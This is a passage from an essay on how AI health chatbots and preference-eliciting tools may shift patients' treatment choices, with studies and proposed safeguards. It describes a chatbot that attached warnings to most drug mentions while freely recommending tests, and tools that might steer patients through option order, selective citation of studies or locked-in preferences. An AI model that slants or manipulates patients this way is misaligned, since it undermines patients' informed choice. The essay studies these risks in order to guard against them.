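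Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Suppose the patient gives 60% of the weight to her self at w = 0.7 and 40% to a future self at w = 0.2. Drug B then scores 0.65, M 0.63 and A 0.60. B scores highest although neither self ranks it first, which seems a reasonable compromise if she expects to change anyway. But she has to choose the weights and measure both selves' utilities on a shared scale. And if the tool's messages created the later self, giving that self 40% of the weight rewards the tool's persuasion.

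That raises the question of whether preferences that people adapt to their circumstances deserve full weight. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster argues that preferences people unconsciously adjust to fit their options are a poor guide to what is good for them. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue similarly that people living with inequality may have learned to want less.

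Donald Bruckner replies in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adapted preferences are rational, and that they should be judged by whether the person endorses them on reflection. A more practical reason to respect them is that a patient who has adjusted to a tremor and says she is content knows from experience what living with one is like, which a doctor who doubts her can only guess.

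Each view seems right about some patients. If a patient has grown used to mild nausea, her new preference deserves full respect. If she has given up on feeling well because she read in a tool's output that few people do, her preference rests on a false belief, and the remedy is to tell her about the other drugs and ask again. Both patients should be able to decide their own treatment, but developers should not count the second patient's contentment as a success for their tool.

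### What chatbots have changed so far

The largest experiment on a chatbot's influence in a clinic is *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), conducted in a public hospital in Sichuan, China. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments and compared 11,666 visits to the same group of doctors. The offer cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Patients who were offered the chatbot used it before only 17% of their visits. If the whole effect came from those visits, the share of them that ended in a prescription fell by about 27 points.

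The chatbot attached warnings to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. It was also usually the one to bring up medication, mentioning it in 59% of its replies, compared with 11% of patients' messages. Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to safeguards that AI developers build into their models, partly to limit their legal liability. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment could not test it.

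The changes were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, so patients probably brought the advice to their appointments. Fewer prescriptions may well be an improvement in a system known for overprescribing. In the following months, the drop in prescribing faded, but the same patients continued to have slightly more tests (1.6 points). The study did not measure patients' priorities, so patients may have cared more about side effects or may simply have learned about them.

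People also say that they act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed health, careers or relationships said they had followed its advice (73.0% for health). In a control group that had talked about hobbies, 59.5% said the same, so the 16-point difference is a fairer estimate of the effect. The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The record that lets preference software fit its advice to a patient may therefore also make her more likely to accept it.

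Deliberate persuasion has had shorter-lived effects. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) split 1,297 parents between no message, official health leaflets and two chatbots instructed to encourage vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. The chatbot conversations lasted about three minutes. Immediately afterward, parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating their child was 0.48 standard deviations higher with the standard chatbot than with no message, 0.33 higher with a chattier version and 0.53 higher with the leaflets. By day 45, only the leaflets still had an effect, and none of the three had increased reported vaccinations.

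Two other experiments found no effect on decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the 572 people in the final sample decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Discussing the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change how much they gave. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios using one of three chatbots or, in the control group, any other source they liked. The chatbots alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group, so they may not have taken in the chatbots' advice, which would limit its effect on their decisions.

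These results suggest that chatbots can change immediate intentions and some clinical decisions, but lasting changes are harder to show. Most of the experiments used a single short conversation, and several used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study, describes patients who consulted chatbots before, during and after treatment, for example to compare three kinds of surgery. No experiment seems to have measured whether months of such use change how patients weigh relief against side effects.

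### Safeguards against unwanted influence

Recording the patient's preferences before she sees any advice lets the clinic compare them with her later answers. The comparison is only useful alongside patients who did not use the tool, because preferences change anyway, as they did in the Dutch hay fever trial. The direction of the changes reveals more than their number. If 40 of 100 patients change their minds, the tool is probably steering them if 35 of the 40 move toward the drug it lists first, but probably not if half move in each direction.

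Asking patients for their preferences before giving advice also affects those preferences. Kanwal and Tran point out that eliciting a preference can help to form it. In the charity experiment, people who received advice had stated a preference beforehand, which may have made them less willing to change it. Some reluctance to change might protect a patient from a persuasive tool, but too much would keep her committed to a preference that was only a guess.

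Neutral wording is already a standard for decision aids. Abhyankar and colleagues define a balanced aid as one that presents the options completely and without bias, in both content and format. In six studies of aids that set the options side by side, 71% to 96% of users judged the aid balanced, compared with 48% and 57% in two studies of aids that did not. These were separate studies of different aids, so the layout may not explain the gap. A more serious problem is that only users rated the balance, and they cannot notice a side effect that the aid leaves out.

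Developers can test for slant more directly by randomly varying the order of the drugs and the wording of their descriptions. If patients choose sertraline much more often when it comes first, the order is influencing them, whether or not they feel any pressure. The tool could then rotate the order. Varying the wording would also help distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* warns that a chatbot might manipulate patients by citing only the studies that favor one treatment.

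A tool can also show the patient her earlier answers. Reading "In March you said that feeling fully well mattered most" may remind her of a goal that months of partial relief have made her forget. It could also make her feel pressure to be consistent, so it is better to ask for her new answer first, then show her the old one and ask what changed. This seems sensible and easy to do, but there is little evidence on whether it works.

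The choice of outcome matters more, because it determines what the tool learns to do. In the example, drug M would score highest on satisfaction and probably on adherence too, since few people stop a drug that causes no trouble. A depression score from an assessor who didn't know about the tool would show she was still ill. The Chinese trial shows the opposite risk. Patients with access to the chatbot reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow their doctors' advice (though only 13% of patients answered the survey), but some of them may have been right to decline a drug they didn't need. A tool should therefore have to do well on symptoms, side effects and informed choice as well as on satisfaction and adherence. Weighing these is a value judgment, and patients should have a say in it.

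If a patient can stop a treatment, clinicians can ask for her consent again after she has tried it. Her agreement to continue after four weeks is better informed than her agreement to start. Consent should also cover the tool, including the outcome its developers trained it to improve and whether it will send messages encouraging her to stay on a drug.

Renewed consent can still fail if the tool has already changed the patient's preferences. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining, noting that a person whose preferences a system has locked in may ask for more of the same. It would help if someone other than the tool asked the patient whether she wants to continue and named a real alternative. A patient who has stopped expecting to feel better may say yes to "Are you happy to carry on?" A nurse could instead ask whether she would like to try a drug that is more likely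 to lift her mood but may upset her stomach.
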